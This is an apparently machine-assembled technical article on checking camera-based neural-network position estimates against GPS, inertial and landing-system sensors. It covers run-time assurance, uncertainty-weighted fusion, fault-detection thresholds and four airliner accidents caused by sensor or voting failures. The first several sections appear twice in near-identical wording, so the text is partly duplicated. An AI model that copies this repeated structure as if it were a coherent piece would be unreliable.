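# Combining neural-network outputs with conventional aircraft sensors for safety monitoring

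## How a monitor compares a neural network with other sensors

An aircraft normally finds its position with instruments that don't use machine learning. Receivers for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, measure distances to satellites. An inertial reference system uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to track motion without any outside signal. Near the runway, the radio beams of an instrument landing system mark the approach path. Over the past decade, engineers have worked on adding a camera and a neural network to process its images. A neural network is a program whose numerical parameters come from training, in this case on example images, rather than from a designer's equations. Depending on its training, the network can locate the runway centreline during taxi, the runway corners during an approach, or other aircraft nearby.

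*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) presents a camera as a complement to ground transmitters and satellite navigation because it needs neither ground transmitters nor a direct satellite fix. However, aviation authorities expect a developer to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains why this method fails for a model with millions of learned parameters. The neural network that estimates position from the camera's images can also be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Engineers therefore pair it with a monitor, a function that checks during operation whether another function's output is reliable enough to use. Much of the evidence for that check comes from the aircraft's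 other instruments, because they measure the same position using different physical principles.

### What the network reports

TaxiNet, a research system for taxiing, is among the simplest of these systems. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and for each image the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the aircraft and the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle, and Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The network in a similar pipeline, described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, and it reduces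 each colour image of 360 by 200 pixels (216,000 numbers) to two numbers. The controller has no access to the image, so if the network outputs a cross-track error of 4.0 m, the controller steers to correct 4.0 m even if the estimate is wrong.

Landing networks usually predict where keypoints, known points such as the runway corners, appear in the image. Software then searches for the pose (the aircraft's position and orientation, six numbers in all) from which the surveyed corners would appear at those pixels. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Stanford with Airbus. Its network predicts each corner's location and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and the search gives less weight to corners with large standard deviations. The Airbus system of Klushyn and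 colleagues uses the uncertainties in the corner locations to calculate the uncertainty in the aircraft's position. It then passes the position and its uncertainty to a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement.

A monitor can read a network's estimate, its predicted uncertainty, a score of how unusual the input is, and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network's layers compute. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of using these signals. Some methods record the activations typical of correct predictions and flag departures from them. Others reject outputs with a low confidence score, or estimate uncertainty separately by comparing several networks trained for the same task. Still others look for incoherent outputs,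 such as a detected object that vanishes between frames.

The predicted uncertainty is the signal that matters most for combining sensors, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often errors of each size occur. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them should fall within one reported standard deviation and about 95% within two. A network can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative if it reports the same large uncertainty for every image. A more serious problem, according to Valentin and colleagues, is that calibration can be expected to hold only on the kinds of images the network handles well. On unfamiliar ones, its predictions may be "highly confident yet severely incorrect". The network computes the uncertainty from the same image as the estimate, and largely with the same parameters, so an image that causes an error can also make the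 reported uncertainty wrong.

### How the conventional sources fail

The other instruments are fallible too. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noise from faults in satellite navigation. Thermal effects and multipath, in which a signal bounces off something before reaching the antenna, scatter the measurements around the right value. Faults, such as a jump in a satellite's clock or spoofing (the transmission of counterfeit signals), fall outside the noise model and can move the computed position unacceptably far. Jamming drowns out the signals, and the receiver's loss of position is obvious.

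An inertial navigation system adds up acceleration twice to get position, so over short periods a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½*bt*². An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. Airliner units are much more accurate, but their errors grow in the same way. The system also needs a starting position from another source, and any error in it carries over into every later position.

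An instrument landing system transmits one beam for left-right guidance and another for the descent path. Aircraft or vehicles near the antennas can reflect the signal and bend the beam. The cockpit needle then stays centred while the aircraft follows the bend. The descent-path antenna also produces false paths steeper than the real one. Ground equipment checks the signal near the antenna and shuts down the transmitter if the signal is out of tolerance, but it can miss a disturbance farther out.

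Surveyed runway data can be wrong from the start, because of a typing error or a mismatch between coordinate systems, or can become wrong when the airport moves a runway threshold for construction before the database is updated. The data don't drift or suffer interference, so the error is constant and averaging over time does not reduce it.

In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several sources wrong at the same time. Suppose an aircraft computes one cross-track error from GPS and another from its inertial system, and subtracts the same wrongly surveyed centreline from both positions. Both results shift by the same amount, so they still agree. A network that finds the painted line in the image doesn't use the surveyed line, so it would disagree with them. Two image-reading programs that share a camera also avoid the survey error, but dirt on the lens can make both wrong.

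### Run-time assurance

The aircraft's design must specify where the monitor fits and what it does when it finds a fault. The usual design is run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a function that nobody can fully verify and switches to a simpler, safe behaviour when needed. The industry standard ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes this design. It was written for unmanned aircraft, but its scope allows use on manned ones.

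## How a monitor compares a neural network with other sensors

An aircraft normally finds its position with instruments that involve no machine learning. Receivers for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, measure distances to satellites. An inertial reference system uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to track motion without outside signals. Near the runway, the radio beams of an instrument landing system mark the approach path. Over the past decade, engineers have worked on adding a camera and a neural network that interprets its images. The network is a program whose numerical parameters come from training on example images rather than from a designer's equations. Depending on its training, it can locate the runway centreline during taxi, the corners of the runway during an approach, or other aircraft nearby.

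Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, present cameras as a complement to ground transmitters and satellite navigation because a camera needs neither ground transmitters nor a direct satellite fix. However, the neural network that processes the camera's images is hard to certify. Aviation authorities expect a developer to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it, and Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why this tracing fails for a model with millions of learned parameters. The network can also be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Engineers therefore pair it with a monitor, a function that decides during operation whether to trust another function's output. Much of the evidence for that decision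 comes from the other instruments, because they measure the same position using different physical principles.

### What the network reports

TaxiNet, a research system for taxiing, is one of the simplest of these systems. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and for each image the network outputs the cross-track error (the sideways distance between the aircraft and the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle, and Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft track the centreline to within 1.5 m. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar pipeline that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, so the network reduces 216,000 input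 numbers to two, using about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The controller has no access to the image, so if the network outputs a cross-track error of 4.0 m, the controller steers to correct a 4.0 m error whether or not the aircraft is that far from the centreline.

Landing networks usually predict where keypoints, known points such as the runway corners, appear in the image. Software then searches for the pose (the aircraft's position and orientation, six numbers) from which the surveyed corners would appear at those pixels. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network that outputs each corner's coordinates and a standard deviation for each coordinate, so that the search can give uncertain corners less weight. The Airbus system of Klushyn and colleagues uses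 the corner uncertainties to calculate the uncertainty in the aircraft's position. It then passes the position and its uncertainty to a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement.

A monitor can read several signals from a neural network: the estimate, its predicted uncertainty, a score of how unusual the input is, and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for using these signals. Some methods record the typical activations behind correct predictions and flag departures from them. Others reject outputs with a low confidence score, or estimate uncertainty separately, for instance by comparing the outputs of several networks. Some check for incoherent outputs,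 such as a detected object that vanishes between frames.

The predicted uncertainty matters most for combining sensors, but it helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often errors of each size occur. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them should fall within one reported standard deviation and about 95% within two. A perfectly calibrated network can still be uninformative, for example if it reports the same large uncertainty for every image. More seriously, Valentin and colleagues expect calibration only on images to which the network's training carries over. On unfamiliar images, its predictions may be "highly confident yet severely incorrect". The network computes its uncertainty from the same image as its prediction, and largely with the same parameters, so when the prediction is wrong, the uncertainty may also be wrong.

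### How the conventional sources fail

The other sensors can also be wrong. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noise from faults in satellite navigation. Noise comes from thermal effects and from multipath, where a signal reflects off an object before reaching the antenna, and it scatters measurements around the correct value. Faults, such as a jump in a satellite's clock or spoofing (counterfeit signals), fall outside the noise model and can cause an unacceptably large position error. Jamming drowns out the signals entirely, which is obvious because the receiver loses its position.

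The position error of an inertial system grows without any obvious sign. The system integrates acceleration twice to get position, so over short periods a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. Airliner units have much smaller errors, but these also accumulate. The system also needs a starting position from another source, and any error in it carries over into later positions.

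An instrument landing system transmits one beam for left-right guidance and another for the descent path. Aircraft or vehicles near the antennas can reflect the signal and bend the beam. The cockpit needle then stays centred while the aircraft follows the bend. The descent-path antenna also produces false paths steeper than the real one. Ground equipment checks the signal and shuts the transmitter down if it leaves tolerance, but it does this near the antenna and can miss a disturbance farther out.

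Surveyed runway data can be wrong from the start, because of a typing error or a mismatch between coordinate systems. They can also become wrong when the airport moves a runway threshold for construction work and the database is not updated in time. Because the data do not drift or suffer interference, the error is constant, and averaging over time does not reduce it.

A single cause can also make several sources wrong together, which is called a common-mode failure. If an aircraft computes one cross-track error from GPS and another from its inertial system, but measures both from the same incorrectly surveyed centreline, both results shift by the same amount and still agree. A network that finds the painted centreline in a camera image does not use the surveyed one, so its output would differ from theirs. Two programs that read images from the same camera would also be unaffected by the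 survey error, but dirt on the lens can make both wrong.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is the usual way to build a monitor into an aircraft's design and respond to the faults it finds. The monitor checks a function that nobody can fully verify and switches to a simpler, safe behaviour when needed. ASTM's industry standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes this approach. It was written with unmanned aircraft in mind but allows for manned ones. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group behind the 2021 edition, traces the approach to the "simplex architecture", a 1998 proposal in which a simple, well-verified controller protects a high-performance one.

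ASTM uses the term "complex function" for anything that has not gone through accepted design assurance, which here means the network. Four components surround it, and developers must verify them to the level that a safety assessment requires. An input manager collects trusted and untrusted sensor data and checks them for consistency before the other components use them. A safety monitor checks for misbehaviour in either the complex function or the aircraft as a whole. A recovery function provides a fallback, such as slowing, stopping, going around for another approach or using another navigation source. A switch passes on either the network's output or the recovery function's. A human may serve as the recovery function.

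Under the standard, the monitor acts at a trigger threshold set inside the limit it protects, so that the aircraft can stop before reaching that limit. For example, if an aircraft is taxiing at 10 m/s with its heading 2° off the centreline, the monitor and switch need half a second, and the brakes then slow the aircraft at 2 m/s², it travels 30 m before it stops and drifts about 1 m sideways. The threshold must be at least this sideways distance inside the runway edge, plus any allowance for error in the measured position.

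Nagarajan and colleagues describe two requirements that strongly affect camera systems. First, the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level required for the network's function, so an unverified network can't monitor another. Second, the system must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe at every operating point. If either is missing at some point, the designer must add it or prohibit operation there. A monitor that relies on GPS therefore can't meet the second requirement where GPS is unavailable.

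When a monitor checks the network's output, the network itself does not need to be as reliable. In an illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, an erroneous pitch angle is allowed at most once in a billion approaches, but the network is allowed to miss the runway once in ten thousand. They describe runway detection as a small part of a larger system. It does not operate the controls, and conventional software limits and monitors its output.

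*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, lists four places for the monitor to check.

- **The network's inputs.** The monitor tries to recognise conditions in which the network is known to do badly. This needs no output from the network. Dario and colleagues suggest satellite and inertial data for the purpose, to confirm that the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the range for which the designers built the system.
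- **Its internal state.** Certain patterns of activation go with poor performance or low confidence.
- **Its outputs.** An estimate may break a fixed bound or be inconsistent with other information. A comparison with GPS belongs here.
- **The state of the aircraft.** The monitor checks directly whether the aircraft is still on the runway or within its flight envelope. It can ignore the network entirely, but it needs a trustworthy position of its own, and it reacts only after the aircraft has begun to go wrong.

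Cofer also questions whether anyone can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network, an objection that could defeat the whole approach. For image recognition this may well be impossible, since, as Dario and colleagues note, vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. An aircraft's position, however, can also come from a GPS receiver, which doesn't need to recognise anything in an image.

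### Merging two estimates and comparing them

An aircraft with two estimates of the same quantity can merge them to get a better estimate, or compare them to find out whether something has failed. Both operations use the two readings and their standard deviations, but merging the estimates does not check them for failures.

Suppose that the camera network reports a cross-track error of 4.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and GPS, combined with the surveyed centreline, gives 1.0 m with a standard deviation of 1.2 m. The standard way to merge them is the inverse-variance average, which weights each reading *x* by one over the square of its standard deviation σ:

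x̂ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The camera's weight is 1/0.25 = 4 and the GPS weight is 1/1.44 ≈ 0.69, so the camera gets 85% of the total weight. The weighted average is about 3.6 m. If the errors are independent and have a mean of zero, and the standard deviations are right, this weighting minimizes the expected squared error. The merged estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(4 + 0.69) ≈ 0.46 m, smaller than that of either source. But this figure depends only on the two reported standard deviations, so it would be the same if GPS had put the aircraft 30 m away.

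If GPS is right and the camera is wrong by a constant 3 m, a controller that steers the merged estimate to zero will settle about 2.6 m on the far side of the centreline, well outside Boeing's 1.5 m. Had the network reported a more realistic standard deviation of 2.0 m, the average would have been 1.8 m and the controller would have settled 0.8 m from the line. The camera error is 3 m in both cases, so the larger deviation comes from the network's claim of half-metre accuracy. Klushyn and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own system, where an overconfident network can lead the Kalman filter to give unreliable images too much weight.

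To look for a fault, the monitor divides the difference between the readings by the standard deviation that the difference should have:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) = 3.0 / √(0.25 + 1.44) = 3.0 / 1.3 ≈ 2.3

When both sources are healthy, about 2% of comparisons show a difference at least this large. A monitor would flag this difference as a fault if its threshold were 1.96 standard deviations, which gives 5% false alarms, but not if it were 3.29, which gives 0.1%.

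A stricter limit on false alarms makes the monitor miss more faults. The table shows how often a single comparison would miss a constant error of 3 m or 5 m in one of the two sources, given the standard deviations above.

| Threshold | False alarms | Difference that triggers it | 3 m fault missed | 5 m fault missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 5% | 2.5 m | 36% | 3% |
| 3.29 | 0.1% | 4.3 m | 84% | 29% |

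Neither row looks satisfactory. At ten independent comparisons a second, the 5% test would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, and the 0.1% test one every 100 seconds. Real errors persist from one image to the next, so the alarms would come in clusters. An aircraft that keeps stopping on the runway for no reason is a hazard as well as a nuisance. In the 2017 edition of F3269, ASTM told manufacturers to minimize false triggers because they undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations. Averaging the difference over several seconds reduces the effect of noise that changes quickly, but it delays the alarm. Better sensors help more, because a smaller σ improves both columns.

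The test, like the average, depends on accurate uncertainties. If a network understates its uncertainty, its output dominates the average and the test sets off too many alarms. Overstating the uncertainty does little harm to the average but lets the network's faults pass the test. With the camera's standard deviation at 2.0 m, for example, the same 3 m difference is only 1.3 standard deviations and passes both tests.

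The method extends beyond two readings of one number. In the general form given by Bruvik and colleagues, the monitor divides each residual by its standard deviation and finds the state that minimises the sum of the squares. A residual is the difference between a source's reading and the reading predicted from the estimated state. The monitor then tests whether the remaining sum is too large for noise alone to explain. In the example, the state that minimises the sum is the 3.6 m average, and the remaining sum is 5.3, which is 2.3 squared. A single reading can always be fitted perfectly, so it leaves nothing to test. Satellite receivers apply the same reasoning to surplus satellite signals, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

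Neither the comparison nor the average protects against a common-mode failure, in which one cause adds the same error to both readings. The error cancels in the subtraction, so *z* stays small, and the average contains the full error with a misleadingly small standard deviation.

A disagreement between two readings can reveal a fault without showing which reading is wrong. A difference of 3.0 m is the same whether the camera reads 3 m too high or GPS reads 3 m too low. A third source allows a vote if its errors are independent of the others'. Otherwise the monitor needs other evidence, such as an unusual image or a jump in one reading while the other changed smoothly. A designer could also assume in advance that the network is more likely to be wrong, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often a network fails in conditions absent from its training. Nagarajan and colleagues report that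 the standard requires a clear priority rule for designs with several monitors but leaves the content of the rule to the designer. They name the choice among conflicting monitors as a subject for further research.

When the camera and GPS disagree, the aircraft can sometimes respond without knowing which has failed. While taxiing, for example, it can slow down or stop, whereas switching from the camera to GPS assumes that GPS is right. An aircraft on final approach can't stop, and although it can break off and climb away, it still needs a source to navigate by while it does.

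## Four flights in which conventional sensors disagreed

Airliners carry three copies of many important sensors so that the flight computers can outvote one that fails. This usually works, but on four flights between 2008 and 2018 the sensors or the logic that combined them failed and people were hurt or killed. None of the four aircraft used a neural network, but a monitor that checks a camera against conventional instruments can only be as good as those instruments and the logic that selects among them.

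### Voting among three sensors

In majority voting, the computer averages two readings that are within a set tolerance of each other and rejects the third. With readings of 2.2°, 2.4° and 9.0° and a tolerance of 1°, it averages the first two to get 2.3° and rejects the 9.0°.

Mid-value selection sorts the readings and uses the middle one, here 2.4°. It needs no tolerance and always produces an output. If two of the three sensors are right, the output can't fall outside the range of their readings, because a false third reading either falls between them or leaves one of them in the middle.

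The two methods behave differently when a second sensor fails. In this table the true value is about 2.3° throughout.

| Fault | Readings | Majority vote | Mid-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor wrong | 2.2°, 2.4°, 9.0° | 2.3° | 2.4° |
| Two wrong in opposite directions | −6.0°, 2.4°, 9.0° | no majority | 2.4° |
| Two wrong in the same direction, far apart | 2.2°, 6.0°, 9.0° | no majority | 6.0° |
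| Two wrong and alike | 2.2°, 8.8°, 9.0° | 8.9° | 8.8° |

The last row is the most dangerous. Both methods give a steady, false output, and the majority vote rejects the only correct sensor.

### Qantas 72: brief spikes that passed a filter

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at a cruising altitude of 37,000 feet when it pitched down twice without any command from the pilots. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the event to one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the A330's computers push the nose down before that happens.

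According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the faulty unit probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. This produced spikes (brief false values) that were marked as valid when they reached the flight computers.

The computers compared the three units 25 times a second. If a reading differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. For most quantities, they used the median as their input, a method called mid-value selection.

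The designers made an exception for angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When an aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left one. The designers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side.

An extreme reading from one sensor shifts an average, so the system had two safeguards. It limited how quickly the computed angle could change, and it held the last valid angle for 1.2 seconds whenever sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median.

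Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with two spikes from sensor 1:

1. The first spike exceeded the threshold. The computer held the previous angle, 2.3°, and started its one-second rejection timer.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computer did not reject the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds the hold expired. For one sample, the computer averaged sensors 1 and 2 without limiting the change or checking the result against the median. A second spike was present at that moment, and the average of 50.6° and 2.3° is about 26°.
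4. The second spike lasted another 0.4 seconds or so. When it ended, the limit on the rate of change slowed the return to the correct angle.

At 26°, two automatic corrections moved the elevators (the control surfaces that pitch the aircraft) a combined 10° nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch.

Each flight computer also checked its own calculations by computing the elevator position separately in two channels. Because the channels sampled the sensor data at slightly different times, the spikes made their results differ, and the first computer gave up control of the elevators. But the computers that took over used the same algorithm and faulty data, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes after the first pitch-down. A backup that uses the same sensors and algorithm as the system it replaces offers little protection against a fault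 in either.

The ATSB found no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. A fault this rare is unlikely to appear in flight testing. Engineers would have a better chance of finding it by working through what the filter does when each timer expires. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

A monitor needs a persistence check, which requires a discrepancy to last for some time before the monitor acts on it. Without this check, a single bad sample could make the monitor reject a good sensor. The check also has to handle intermittent faults, for example by counting repeated spikes over a longer period. Before readmitting a sensor's data, the monitor should compare that sensor with the others again.

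Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection already had an effective persistence check. It acted only after the computed angle of attack had been too high for two seconds. The computer would reject any unit whose readings stayed wrong for more than one second, so spikes from one unit could not trigger the protection. But the check also delays the response to a real stall by two seconds.

### XL Airways Germany 888T: two stuck sensors and one correct one

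When Airbus developed the A330, it also considered what would happen if two angle-of-attack sensors were wrong by similar amounts. The ATSB explains that the algorithm would reject the correct sensor and average the two wrong ones. Airbus judged such a double failure "extremely improbable", which European guidance defined as less than once in a billion flight hours.

A figure that low is easy to reach if the sensors fail independently. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't hold when the failures share a cause. On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after Qantas 72, a single cause blocked two of the three sensors on an A320, a smaller Airbus.

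XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was flying a series of checks near Perpignan, France. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise. The sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8° according to findings by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reproduced in Albright (2016). Both angles were normal for cruise, and the aircraft's monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

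BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) report in *Hands across the sea* that the two blocked sensors were on opposite sides of the fuselage. That separation helps against sideslip, but it did not protect the sensors from the water.

During the approach, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its automatic stall protection, but the protection never activated. The stall warning did sound, at 99 knots, because the third sensor was still working. One working sensor was enough to trigger the warning but not the protection. Either voting method would also have failed on these readings. If the third sensor had read 15°, for instance, mid-value selection would have given 4.2°, and a majority vote would have rejected the 15° reading.

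The stuck sensors also made the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays wrong. In steady flight, lift equals weight, and lift depends on the square of the airspeed *V* and on a lift coefficient *C* that increases with the angle of attack α. The speed at which the wing would reach its limiting angle is therefore

V_limit = V × √(C(α) / C(α_limit))

Normally α increases as the aircraft slows, and V_limit stays constant. With α stuck, the square root is constant instead, so V_limit falls in proportion to the airspeed. If the root were 0.7, the display would show a limit of 105 knots at an airspeed of 150 knots, and 70 knots at 100. However much the pilots slowed, they would never reach the displayed limit. The BEA found that the displayed limits were too low and proportional to airspeed.

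The same relation between lift and weight provides a plausibility test, which checks a reading against the aircraft's other data. On the A320, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. The two figures diverged, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it. The comparison had detected an inconsistency that voting could not, yet the stall protection still didn't work.

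An inertial system provides another way to check the angle-of-attack sensors. With the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the flight-path angle. When the stall warning sounded, the nose was 18.6° above the horizon, and the recorded speed and altitude indicated a descent angle of about 1.5°. The angle of attack was therefore about 20°, while the stuck sensors still read about 4°. Sensor readings need correcting for the airflow around the fuselage, but that could hardly account for a 16° gap. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* recommends this kind of comparison because several sensors can agree and still be wrong.

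The switch to a simpler control mode then made recovery harder, which shows that a fallback has to work from whatever state the previous mode leaves behind. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. After the stall warning, the aircraft rolled and pitched so sharply that its airspeed readings diverged. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to a mode without automatic trim. The stabiliser stayed at full nose-up, and the captain didn't move it by hand. With the engines at high thrust, he couldn't keep the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

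In 2014, sensors 1 and 2 froze on another aircraft of the same family, an A321 near Pamplona, Spain, with the opposite effect. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* gives the frozen reading as 4.5°, 0.3° above the protection threshold for the aircraft's airspeed. The protection therefore pushed the nose down when there was no danger of a stall. A flight computer later rejected the data from the third unit, the only one whose sensor had not frozen. The aircraft landed safely.

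Any monitor that relies on voting needs evidence that its sources fail independently. The analysis behind that evidence has to cover maintenance, cleaning and weather as well as wiring and software. It is unlikely to find every shared cause of failure, so the monitor also needs a plausibility test based on a different physical measurement. The result of that test has to reach the function that depends on the sensor.

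### Air France 447: no airspeed to trust

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable airspeed over the Atlantic. An aircraft measures airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The computer subtracts the pressure of the surrounding air, and the difference increases with the square of the speed. The A330's probes were heated, but according to the BEA, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, ice crystals build up inside a probe if they enter faster than the heater and drain holes can remove them, while those that hit the outside bounce off and leave no visible ice.

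The speed on the left display fell from 274 knots (507 km/h) to 52 within about two seconds. At 52 knots, the measured pressure difference was about 4% of its value at 274 knots. The standby instrument dropped from 275 knots to 139, recovered to 270 for about four seconds and then fell to 73. According to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for up to 61.

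The fault was detectable here because the readings became inconsistent. The flight control system worked as designed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections. Mid-value selection alone would have been worse, because when two of three probes are blocked, the middle reading can be a false low speed, and an autopilot using it would have tried to accelerate.

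A check against the inertial sensors would also have exposed the fault. Losing 222 knots in two seconds requires a deceleration of more than five times gravity, which the accelerometers would have registered had it been real. But inertial sensors could not have replaced the probes for long, because they measure motion relative to the ground, and airspeed also depends on the wind. A computer could use their measurements to update the last good airspeed for a short time, but the error would grow as the wind changed.

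The pilots now had to fly the aircraft by hand without reliable speed readings. BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012) lists the crew's failure to connect the lost speed readings with the appropriate procedure, and control inputs that destabilised the flight path. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the ocean, killing everyone on board.

The computers correctly rejected the speeds, so a better test of the readings would not by itself have prevented this accident. A designer also has to define what the aircraft does when no source is reliable, and that action must not depend on the missing measurement. When airspeed is unreliable, pilots can set a known pitch angle and engine thrust, which together keep the speed within a safe range. A computer could do the same. Since the probes recovered in about a minute, even a temporary fallback might have been enough. Handing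 control to a person is a sound fallback only if that person can recognise the situation and respond in the time available.

### Lion Air 610: a function that read one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the nose at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser. The original version of MCAS used only one sensor at a time.

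On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor. Mechanics had replaced the sensor the day before, and Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, reports that the installation left it with an undetected bias of 21°. At a true angle of 5°, it would have read 26° while a healthy right sensor read 5°. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), states that the faulty sensor was the only one supplying MCAS. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

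Comparing the two sensors would have easily revealed the fault. Boeing had already built such a comparison into the displays of an earlier model, the 737-800. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* quotes the BEA's description of this feature, which displays a message when the sensors differ by more than 10° for at least ten seconds. The 21° bias is more than twice that limit. But the message only informs the pilots. To protect the aircraft directly, the comparison must be able to stop the function that uses the sensor.

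Boeing's safety analysis assumed that the pilots would handle a malfunction. According to Airline Ratings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew were wrong, and that repeated MCAS activations did not fit the "major" hazard category Boeing had assigned. In the European guidance that the ATSB describes, "major" is two levels below "catastrophic". An overly optimistic assumption about the fallback can therefore make relying on a single sensor seem acceptable in a safety analysis.

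Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after a second crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2020), reviewed the redesign and listed as the first safety issue that MCAS had relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. It also listed MCAS's repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

In the new design, the flight control computer compares both sensors, and MCAS does not act on their readings if they differ by more than 5.5°. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX After Two Deadly Crashes*, which draws on the FAA's summary, also reports that MCAS can now give only one nose-down command each time the angle of attack becomes high. Previously, MCAS could act again after the pilots reset it by using the electric trim switches. The alert for disagreeing sensors, which used to depend on an optional gauge,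 is now always active. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the new flight control software and the alert among the required changes.

The redesigned MCAS switches off when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, because the difference between their readings can't show which one is right. If MCAS always used the higher reading, a falsely high one would trigger it, as in the Lion Air accident. If it always used the lower reading, a sensor stuck at a low angle would keep it from acting when needed. Switching it off is acceptable only because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

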